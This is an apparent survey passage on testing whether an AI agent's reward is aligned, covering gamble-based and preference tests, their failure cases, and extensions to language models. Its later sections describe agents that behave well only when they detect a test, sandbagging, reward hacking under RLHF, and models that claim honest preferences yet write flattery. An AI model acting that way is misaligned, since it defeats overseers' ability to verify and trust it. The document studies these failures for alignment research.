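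Brown and colleagues adapted the gambles from Amin and Singh, who used them to learn an unknown reward. Amin and Singh's learner doesn't know which states the agent likes best and least, so it finds them through a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, with many pairs in the same environment. It then runs a binary search in every remaining state at once, raising or lowering the odds of each gamble according to the agent's last choice. Learning d normalised rewards to within ε takes a number of policy queries proportional to log(d/ε).

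With 100 states, the learner needs up to 18 policy queries: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and four to narrow every other reward to within 0.05. With 10,000 states, it needs up to 32. The tester always needs two queries, because they already know where each search should end and only have to check just below and just above that point.

Amin and Singh use ε for an error in the reward, whereas Brown and colleagues use it for a loss in value. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, a learner has to learn the rewards to within ε(1 − γ)/2.

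### Where the theorem fails

A rational agent with a constant reward can stay at low odds, gamble at high odds and so pass the test. In a third environment, it might choose the worst state over the best, losing 9 points when γ = 0.9. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it passes the three-state test one time in four. A coin-tossing agent would almost certainly fail if it had to get 98 states right in each environment, but rational agents can break ties in any way. Amin and Singh note that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, and their own guarantee excludes it, but Theorem 2 does not.

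A perfectly aligned agent can also fail. Suppose a grid has ten water cells, all with the lowest reward, and the tester picks one as the worst state. At low odds, an agent in any of the other nine can stay where it is or move to the chosen cell for good. The two options are equally bad, but the agent passes only if it stays in all nine cases. If it has exactly the tester's reward and tosses a coin in each cell, it passes with probability (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. Ties for the highest reward cause the same problem at high odds. Such ties are normal when a reward depends on a few features, because cells with the same features have the same reward.

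Brown and colleagues claim in their introduction that two environments can also verify exact alignment. But if ε = 0, the low and high odds are equal, so the two environments are identical. To pass, the agent would have to stay in one and gamble in the other, so a deterministic agent whose choice depends only on the environment would always fail.

The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary, but the permitted difference between the rewards depends on it. The agent with rewards (1, 0.44, 0) passes the test designed for γ = 0.9. If it later faces a gamble with 43% odds in an environment where γ = 0.99, it stays in the middle state, and the tester loses 0.99 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.97, nearly three times the tolerance. The tester therefore has to design the test for the largest discount factor in the family. If that is 0.99, the gambles need odds of 39.5% and 40.5%. If discount factors can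 come arbitrarily close to 1, no positive margin is small enough for all of them.

Finally, the normal form assumes that tasks never end. Suppose a robot's weights are the tester's white-cell weights with 7 added to each, or (57, 6, −43). Its normalised rewards are the same as the tester's, so it passes at any tolerance above zero. But it would stay in the white cell forever rather than end the task at the goal. To catch this robot, the tester has to count "finished" as a state with a reward of zero. The normalised reward of that state is 0.5 for the tester and 0.43 for the robot, and the robot would fail at a tolerance of 10 points.

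### Repairing the test

To exclude constant rewards, the tester can require strict preferences by asking the agent to name every action it considers optimal. The agent passes if it names only staying at low odds and only gambling at high odds. This test relies on the agent's account of its preferences, because its behaviour alone can't show that it is indifferent.

On its own, this repair makes the problem of tied states worse, because an agent that shares the tester's reward would now always fail. The tester can break the ties by slightly changing what happens when the agent stays. At high odds, staying in one of the tied best states carries a small chance of falling into the worst state. At low odds, staying in one of the tied worst states carries the same chance of moving to the best state. An agent that shares the tester's reward now has a strict preference everywhere and passes. With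 γ = 0.9, a chance of just under 0.5% is small enough to keep the agent's rewards for tied states within the usual margin of 0.05.

Requiring strict preferences doesn't work when ε = 0, because an aligned agent is then indifferent between staying and gambling in every state. The tester could instead require the agent to report this indifference. Only agents whose reward is a rescaled version of the tester's, constant, or the exact opposite of the tester's would pass. A second environment, in which the agent must strictly prefer the best state to the worst, rules out the last two. Together the two environments verify exact alignment in all tasks that never end, but an agent whose rewards contain any rounding error would fail.

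*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a different set-up that avoids both constant rewards and tied states. Each task adds a known reward to the human's own. For a self-driving car, the human's own reward might represent courtesy to other drivers, and the task reward might be for parking. A learner who can choose the task rewards freely needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

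The same idea gives a two-query alignment test. In each state, the agent can stay or move permanently to the worst state, which has a normalised reward of 0 and no charge. For the middle state in the example, the tester charges 0.35 per step for staying, then 0.45. The agent should stay at the first charge and leave at the second. An agent with a constant reward leaves at the first charge, so it fails. The test also works for tied states because the charge can be negative or greater than 1.

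This test requires the agent to weigh the charge exactly as the tester does. An agent whose rewards are all twice the tester's would stay at both charges and fail, although it behaves the same as an agent with the tester's rewards in tasks with no added reward. The tester should fail it if future tasks will include added rewards. Amin and colleagues prove that when tasks can add any reward, two reward functions are equivalent only if they differ by a constant.

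They also multiply all values by 1 − γ, which turns a total into an average reward per step. If the tester states the tolerance in those units, a difference of ε/2 between the rewards is acceptable at every discount factor, so the tester no longer needs to know the largest one.

### A finite list of environments

None of these repairs helps a tester who can't build the gambles. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can shape an agent's environment at will. But a tester may know which environments the agent will work in. For this case, Brown and colleagues suggest intersecting the aligned reward polytopes of all those environments, and leave the details to future work.

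The tester stacks the rows of Δ from every environment and removes the redundant ones. An agent whose weights give a positive result on every remaining row is exactly aligned in every environment on the list, subject to the earlier caveat about ties in the tester's own reward. At the fork, the white route's feature counts minus the water route's are (0, 0.9, −0.9). Adding this row to the two white-cell rows gives

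(0.09, −0.9, 0), (0.09, 0, −0.9) and (0, 0.9, −0.9).

The middle row is the sum of the other two, so the tester can remove it. The test for both environments is no longer than the test for one. The robot with weights (1, 0.05, 0.08) now fails, because it scores −0.027 on the last row.

The tester could also have caught it with a preference query in the white cell, by asking whether the robot would rather wait one step before going to the goal or go through the water. Subtracting one trajectory's feature counts from the other's gives the same row as the fork. Questions about two poor trajectories make a test too strict for a single environment, but they can reveal a preference that matters in another.

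In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how to teach rewards and similarly found that unlimited comparisons between trajectories narrow down the reward further than unlimited demonstrations. With only five queries, demonstrations were more informative because each one implies many comparisons.

They also prove that some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback a learner receives in a single environment. For example, if every depot has a lamp and no lamp stands alone, an agent with weights of −10 for depots and 20 for lamps answers every question the same way as a tester with weights of 10 and 0. In a second environment where some lamps stand alone, the agent would go to one of those lamps instead of a depot.

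Their algorithm extends Set Cover Optimal Teaching to several environments. It greedily selects the environments that reveal the most new constraints on the reward, then selects the feedback within them. In one experiment, they generated 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells and held out ten. Demonstrations from an average of 4.3 grids revealed every constraint available in training, and the learned reward led to no loss in the held-out grids. In a second domain, with lava, the algorithm needed between 5.5 and 12 environments, depending on the type of feedback. The results suggest that a tester could also cover a long list of environments with a few well-chosen ones. But, like the earlier teaching results, they measure one learner's average loss, not a false positive rate.

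If the list is too long to check in full, the tester can draw environments from it at random. By the same calculation as for random action queries, if a rational agent's reported weights pass the exact test in all 299 independent draws, then at 95% confidence the agent is aligned in at least 99% of the environments. The tester could also search for difficult cases. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes work by He and Dragan in which a learner searches for an edge-case environment where its current reward fails, so that a human can correct it.

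Sometimes a tester can change an environment but not redesign it. Amin and Singh studied a learner who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their best single-maze method still misjudged at least one cell's reward by more than 5. Walls can serve a similar purpose to gambles because a more distant reward is worth less. In one of their mazes, the agent reveals that it prefers a cell at most four steps away to a better one at least 11 steps away.

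Two ordinary environments may also be enough if the agent reveals the probability of each action, not just its favourite. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Their action probabilities show how much better they consider one action than another. One environment leaves an unknown value for each state, but a second can supply the missing equations. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

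That condition always fails if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, and then no number of environments identifies the reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits the agent's behaviour in two environments must lead to optimal behaviour in a third. This guarantee is enough for a verifier, even though the reward itself remains uncertain.

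When nobody can choose or foresee the environments, one alternative is to limit the number of mistakes the agent makes. In the second setting that Amin, Jiang and Singh study, tasks arrive in any order, and the human demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent's policy loses more than ε. After each mistake, the agent discards the rewards that the demonstration rules out. With d features, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. The human still has to check every policy, because the guarantee doesn't limit when the last mistake can occur.

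## What happens when the assumptions fail, and do the tests carry over to language models?

The tests in the earlier sections assume that the agent's reward uses the same features as the tester's, that the agent chooses rationally, and that it behaves the same way after the test as during it. A language model may violate all these assumptions. The worked examples and calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

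### Features that no question covers

Suppose the car from the driving example has the tester's exact weights of 0.5 for lane-keeping, 0.3 for progress and −0.8 for closeness to another car. Its reward also has a fourth feature the tester never thought of, a gain of 2 for driving on the hard shoulder (the emergency strip beside a motorway). The two questions in the test compare drives on roads without a hard shoulder, so the car scores 1.3 and 0.7, as the tester would, and passes.

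On a motorway, the car can keep to its lane or use the shoulder. The lane's advantage over the shoulder in the listed features is (2, −0.5, 0), which is worth 0.85 to the tester. The car's own relative score for the lane is 0.85 − 2 = −1.15, so it takes the shoulder.

To put this generally, let Ψ stand for the hidden features and u for the agent's weights on them. The agent prefers trajectory A to trajectory B if

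w′·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) + u·(Ψ(A) − Ψ(B)) > 0.

If trajectories A and B contain the same amount of the hidden feature in every question, the answers contain no information about u. This includes the case where neither trajectory contains the feature.

One of Brown and colleagues' three replies to the worry about shared features is that features can be arbitrarily complex, and can even come from a deep neural network. This expands the range of rewards the tester can write down, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the same features. A tester could guarantee shared features by giving every state its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Any reward that depends only on the state is linear in these features. But a grid of 100 cells then has a feature matrix of rank 100, so the tester has to ask for the reward in all 100 cells, instead of the three that were enough with three shared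 colours.

They also point to techniques for robots that lack features the human has. Such a robot can detect when its features can't explain the human's input, and learn the missing ones by asking about them. The car has the opposite problem. If its features already explain everything the human has shown it, nothing prompts it to ask. The techniques are also used during training, which someone testing a finished car can't repeat.

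Their last reply is that a test can be useful even if the features match only approximately. The tester needs only a reward that some linear combination of features approximates, and could then test robots whose policies work from raw pixels. Lemma 2 from the previous section supports this for errors in the tester's own reward, because small errors in each state can cause the tester only a limited loss. No such limit applies to the agent's private features, because u can be any size. The reply therefore supports writing a test with approximate features, but doesn't justify trusting an agent that passes it.

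### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose an agent shares the tester's values and drives well, but answers each preference query correctly only 73% of the time. The choice model used to learn the tester's values predicts about this accuracy when two drives differ in value by 1. The shortest perfect test in the driving experiment has six questions, and the agent would pass a test of that length with probability 0.73⁶, or about 15%.

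The tester could lower the pass mark, or ask each question several times and count the majority answer. The table compares these options for the noisy agent, an agent that guesses, and one that always gets five questions right and one wrong.

| Pass mark | Noisy but aligned | Guessing | Always wrong on one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 15% | 2% | never passes |
| 5 of 6 | 49% | 11% | always passes |
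| 4 of 6 | 80% | 34% | always passes |
| 6 of 6, each by majority of 25 answers | 96% | 2% | never passes |

A lower pass mark is a bad choice for a test this short. Linear programming has already removed every question whose answer follows from the others, so each remaining question rules out some rewards that the others don't. An agent that consistently gets even one question wrong has a reward the tester meant to exclude.

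Asking each of the six questions 25 times avoids this problem but takes 150 answers. It also works only if the agent's mistakes are independent. A deterministic agent that gets a question wrong will get it wrong all 25 times, so the tester would have to vary the question, for example by finding other pairs of trajectories with the same difference in features.

Brown and colleagues suggest that filtering out questions with a small value gap extends the test to agents with bounded rationality, which can't always find the best option. The filter helps with noise. If every remaining gap is at least 3 on the agent's own scale, then under the choice model an aligned agent answers each question correctly at least 95% of the time and passes a six-question test at least 75% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 95% takes gaps of about 4.8. But a tester who keeps only questions with gaps that large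 will miss agents that make mistakes only on questions with smaller gaps.

Other agents reason badly in a consistent way. Suppose the delivery robot has the same weights as the tester, −2 for the flowerbed and 10 for the depot, but considers only rewards at most two steps away. At the gate, it calculates that cutting across the flowerbed is worth −1.8 + 8.1 = 6.3. The depot is three steps away along the path, so the robot values the path at 0 and cuts across. If the tester asks for its weights, the robot passes. It also passes if the tester shows it both complete routes and asks which is better, because it can then add up all the rewards. The tester can detect the flaw by asking what the robot would do at the gate.

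The tests that are exact for rational agents fail when the agent isn't rational, because they check only its reward and assume that it plans rationally. Brown and colleagues recommend their action tests for agents that may not be perfectly rational, and leave a theory of such agents to future work. An action test checks planning and reward together in the states it covers, but without rationality, a correct action in one state no longer predicts what the agent will do in another.

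### Agents that can tell they are being tested

An agent can also pass by behaving well only during the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of identifiability, which asks whether the evidence could ever separate one explanation of an agent's behaviour from another. The argument uses these definitions:

- An evaluation regime E is a test procedure that lets the tester observe a finite set of interaction histories, or sequences of inputs and responses.
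- An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how the agent behaves in every possible history, including those outside the test.
- An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries any information about whether a test is under way.
- A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the tester might observe.

The signal can be as simple as the format of the questions, and the agent doesn't need to understand what a test is. Santos-Grueiro calls different hypotheses about alignment normatively indistinguishable when they lead to identical observations.

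The main theorem has three conditions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on Z.
3. Two different hypotheses lead to the same behaviour in every tested history but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test that uses this regime can then tell the two hypotheses apart. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of each history as the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's responses, averaged over the signal. If the response probabilities in every tested history are the same under both hypotheses, then so is the probability of every set of results, and no rule for interpreting the results can do better than chance.

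The proof relies on the two hypotheses agreeing wherever the tester looks. It never uses the condition about policies that depend on Z, so the theorem would also hold for an agent that ignores all signs of testing but misbehaves in one untested state. With evaluation awareness, however, covering every state is no longer enough. If an agent can tell a test from ordinary use, a tester who asks about all 100 cells of a grid has covered only half of the 200 cases that matter. This problem also affects deterministic agents, whereas Proposition 1 depended on agents that act at random.

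Any sign that the robot is being tested is, in the terms used earlier, a hidden feature with the same value in every question. Suppose a robot has the tester's weights of (50, −1, −50) for goal, white and water during a test, but at all other times gets 6 for each step in a white cell. It answers every question as the tester would. Outside the test, staying in the white cell forever is worth 60 to the robot and going to the goal is worth 51, so it stays, which is worth 54 less by the tester's reward than going to the goal. The robot is perfectly rational, and its answers accurately reflect the reward it has during the test.

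Santos-Grueiro's definition of verifiability is stricter than a tester needs. The delivery robots with weights (−2, 10) and (−1, 10) take the same actions everywhere, so no action query can tell them apart, but both are aligned. The theorem rules out alignment verification only when one of two indistinguishable hypotheses is aligned and the other isn't.

A simulation illustrates the more serious case. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava on a 10-by-10 grid. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids lava. Another takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 episodes each under test, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%, so the shortcut must have been fatal almost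 every time the second agent took it. Testing a few layouts without guardrails would have revealed the problem, but the tester would have needed to suspect that guardrails mattered.

The amount by which behaviour can change depends on how much the signal reveals. If test and ordinary use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2·I(Z; R)),

where R is the situation (test or ordinary use), I(Z; R) is the information that the signal carries about it, measured in natural logarithms, and V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two. If the signal carries no information, the agent must behave the same way in both. For a yes-or-no signal that is right 60% of the time, the bound is 20 percentage points. At 90% it is 86 points, and for a perfect signal it exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out.

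A tester should therefore make the test look as much like ordinary use as possible, but the shortest tests include situations an agent would never otherwise meet. One of their questions compares trajectories that start in lava and bump into the edge of the grid, and the two-environment test consists entirely of gambles with rigged odds. Action queries drawn from a log of real situations are much harder to recognise as a test, but the tester needs hundreds of them and still learns little about rare situations.

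Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows that a sufficiently restricted class of agents could still be identifiable, which is how Brown and colleagues obtained their exact tests. Santos-Grueiro also doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless, that a compliant agent must be deceptive, or that benchmarks are invalid for the situations they cover. In a demonstration, a small language model complies whenever an explicit sign of evaluation is present and behaves differently without it. This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. As evidence that the concern is practical, Santos-Grueiro cites studies in which language models adapted to assessment settings, including by sandbagging (performing below their ability).

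The proposed solution is to observe the model's internal activity as well as its responses. This could let the tester distinguish between two models that give identical answers but compute them differently. But two aligned models can also differ internally, so the tester needs to know which differences predict misbehaviour. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can give robust guarantees.

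### Recovering a reward from a language model

A tester who can't rely on a language model's description of its own reward can try to infer the reward from the model's responses. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from the model it started as. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model (reward hacking), for instance by padding its answers.

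Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward by comparing the trained model with its baseline. If the training found the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the reward of response y to prompt x satisfies

R(x, y)/β = ln(trained probability of y / baseline probability of y) + a constant for that prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the baseline model gives each of two responses half the time, and the trained model gives them 73% and 27% of the time. The first response must then have a reward about β higher than the second. The constant cancels within a prompt, so the comparison does not reveal whether one prompt's responses are better than another's.

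Beigi and colleagues train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four baseline responses to the same prompt. They use the network's scores as the recovered reward.

The method still assumes that a single reward explains the agent's behaviour, but it replaces strict rationality with a model in which worse responses are less likely but possible. The tester doesn't need to know the features in advance, because the network learns its own. The language model doesn't have to answer questions about itself. However, the tester needs samples from the baseline model, which a buyer may not have.

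Beigi and colleagues checked the method on language models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. Their introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five reached it. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs of responses. That level of agreement is good for describing general tendencies but poor for an exact test. A recovered reward that gets each comparison right 86% of the time, independently, would get all six questions of a short test right only about 40% of the time.

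A more useful check was to train the baseline model again on the recovered reward and see whether the same behaviour came back. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The paper reports that retraining recovered 96% to 99% of the original gain in true reward. The figure works out slightly lower, at 94%, in its comparison with other methods, where the baseline scored 2.15, the original 4.55 and the retrained model 4.41.

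The retraining check tests whether the reward and the behaviour match, which the original alignment tests assume. But it can't show that the reward is the only one that fits, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can lead to the same policy. Two such rewards could predict the same behaviour on the sampled prompts but different behaviour on new ones. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the method recovers the reward behind its test behaviour.

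Someone still has to judge whether the recovered reward is acceptable. Beigi and colleagues split it into contributions from many separate features and flag those that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. When they compared pairs of hacked and clean responses, ranking by the flagged features placed the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler signals such as length or the reward model's own score. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is of limited use against unanticipated kinds.

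The test also requires many pairs of responses. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and improved little after that.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

A language model can also answer preference queries in words. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome. They reported that the choices were largely coherent, and more so in larger models.

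This is close to the preference test of Brown and colleagues. It also assumes that one set of values underlies all the answers, but it allows for noisy choices. It replaces the shared features with a separate utility for each outcome. As with the grid that had a feature for every cell, this means the tester can't extrapolate to outcomes that weren't on the list.

Verifying a ranking still takes fewer questions than learning one. Learning how a model ranks 100 outcomes takes at least 525 two-way questions in the worst case, because there are 100! possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. Checking a ranking the tester already has takes only 99 questions, one for each pair of neighbours, if the model's preferences are transitive (whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Without transitivity, the tester would have to ask about all 4,950 pairs.

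How the tester asks the questions can also decide the result. A model that always picks the first option would pass all 99 questions if the tester always listed the better outcome first. Asking every question in both orders would expose this. As with tied actions, the tester should also let the model answer that it has no preference, or a model that is indifferent between two outcomes may fail the test by chance.

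A model that ranked every outcome in the opposite order to the tester would be just as coherent as one that agreed with the tester, so coherence is not evidence of alignment. The choices are also between descriptions of outcomes, while alignment concerns what the model does. For a rational agent, the same reward determines both, but a language model might consistently say that it prefers an honest report to a flattering one and still write the flattering one when a user asks for feedback. A tester would therefore have to check whether the fitted utilities predict what the model does in tasks other than answering questions about its preferences.

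### Replacing the reward with requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua drop the most assumptions. Their framework represents human intentions as a population of specific requirements, and it does not need a single true reward, a rational agent or shared features. They call it Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well success on examples carries over to new cases.

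In their driving example, one requirement might measure how closely a car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Meeting the first by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the second. The tester can also sample hazard requirements often, even if hazards are rare on real roads.

Besides the estimate described earlier, which took 3,506 requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a simpler pass-or-fail certificate. Suppose the tester wants to be sure that the system exceeds the permitted loss by more than γ on at most a share ε of requirements, and accepts a probability δ of passing a system that doesn't meet this standard. (Here γ is a margin, not a discount factor.) The tester draws

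2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2γ²) examples for each,

rounds both numbers up, and passes the system only if it meets every requirement on those examples. With ε = δ = 5% and γ = 0.1, this takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. The number of requirements is about twice what the formula for error-free answers would give, because 35 examples might reveal a violation only half the time.

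The certificate limits false positives but not false negatives. Suppose each requirement permits errors in 10% of examples and a system errs in 5% of them. With 35 examples per requirement, the system has about a 9.6% chance of making four or more errors and failing a given requirement. Its chance of passing all 120 requirements is about six in a million. With 500 examples per requirement, it would almost always pass, but the test would need 60,000 examples in total.

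This paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and leaves open how to choose the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of a task uncovered, and that an AI system that writes the requirements may share blind spots with the system under test. Passing the test therefore supports a conclusion only about the population of requirements the tester sampled from.

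The guarantee still assumes stable behaviour, because it treats the sampled examples as representative of each requirement. If a car recognises staged hazards and brakes more carefully for them, its collision rate in the test is a poor guide to its collision rate in real hazards. Drawing the examples from real traffic would make the test harder to recognise, but the tester would have to wait for rare hazards to occur.
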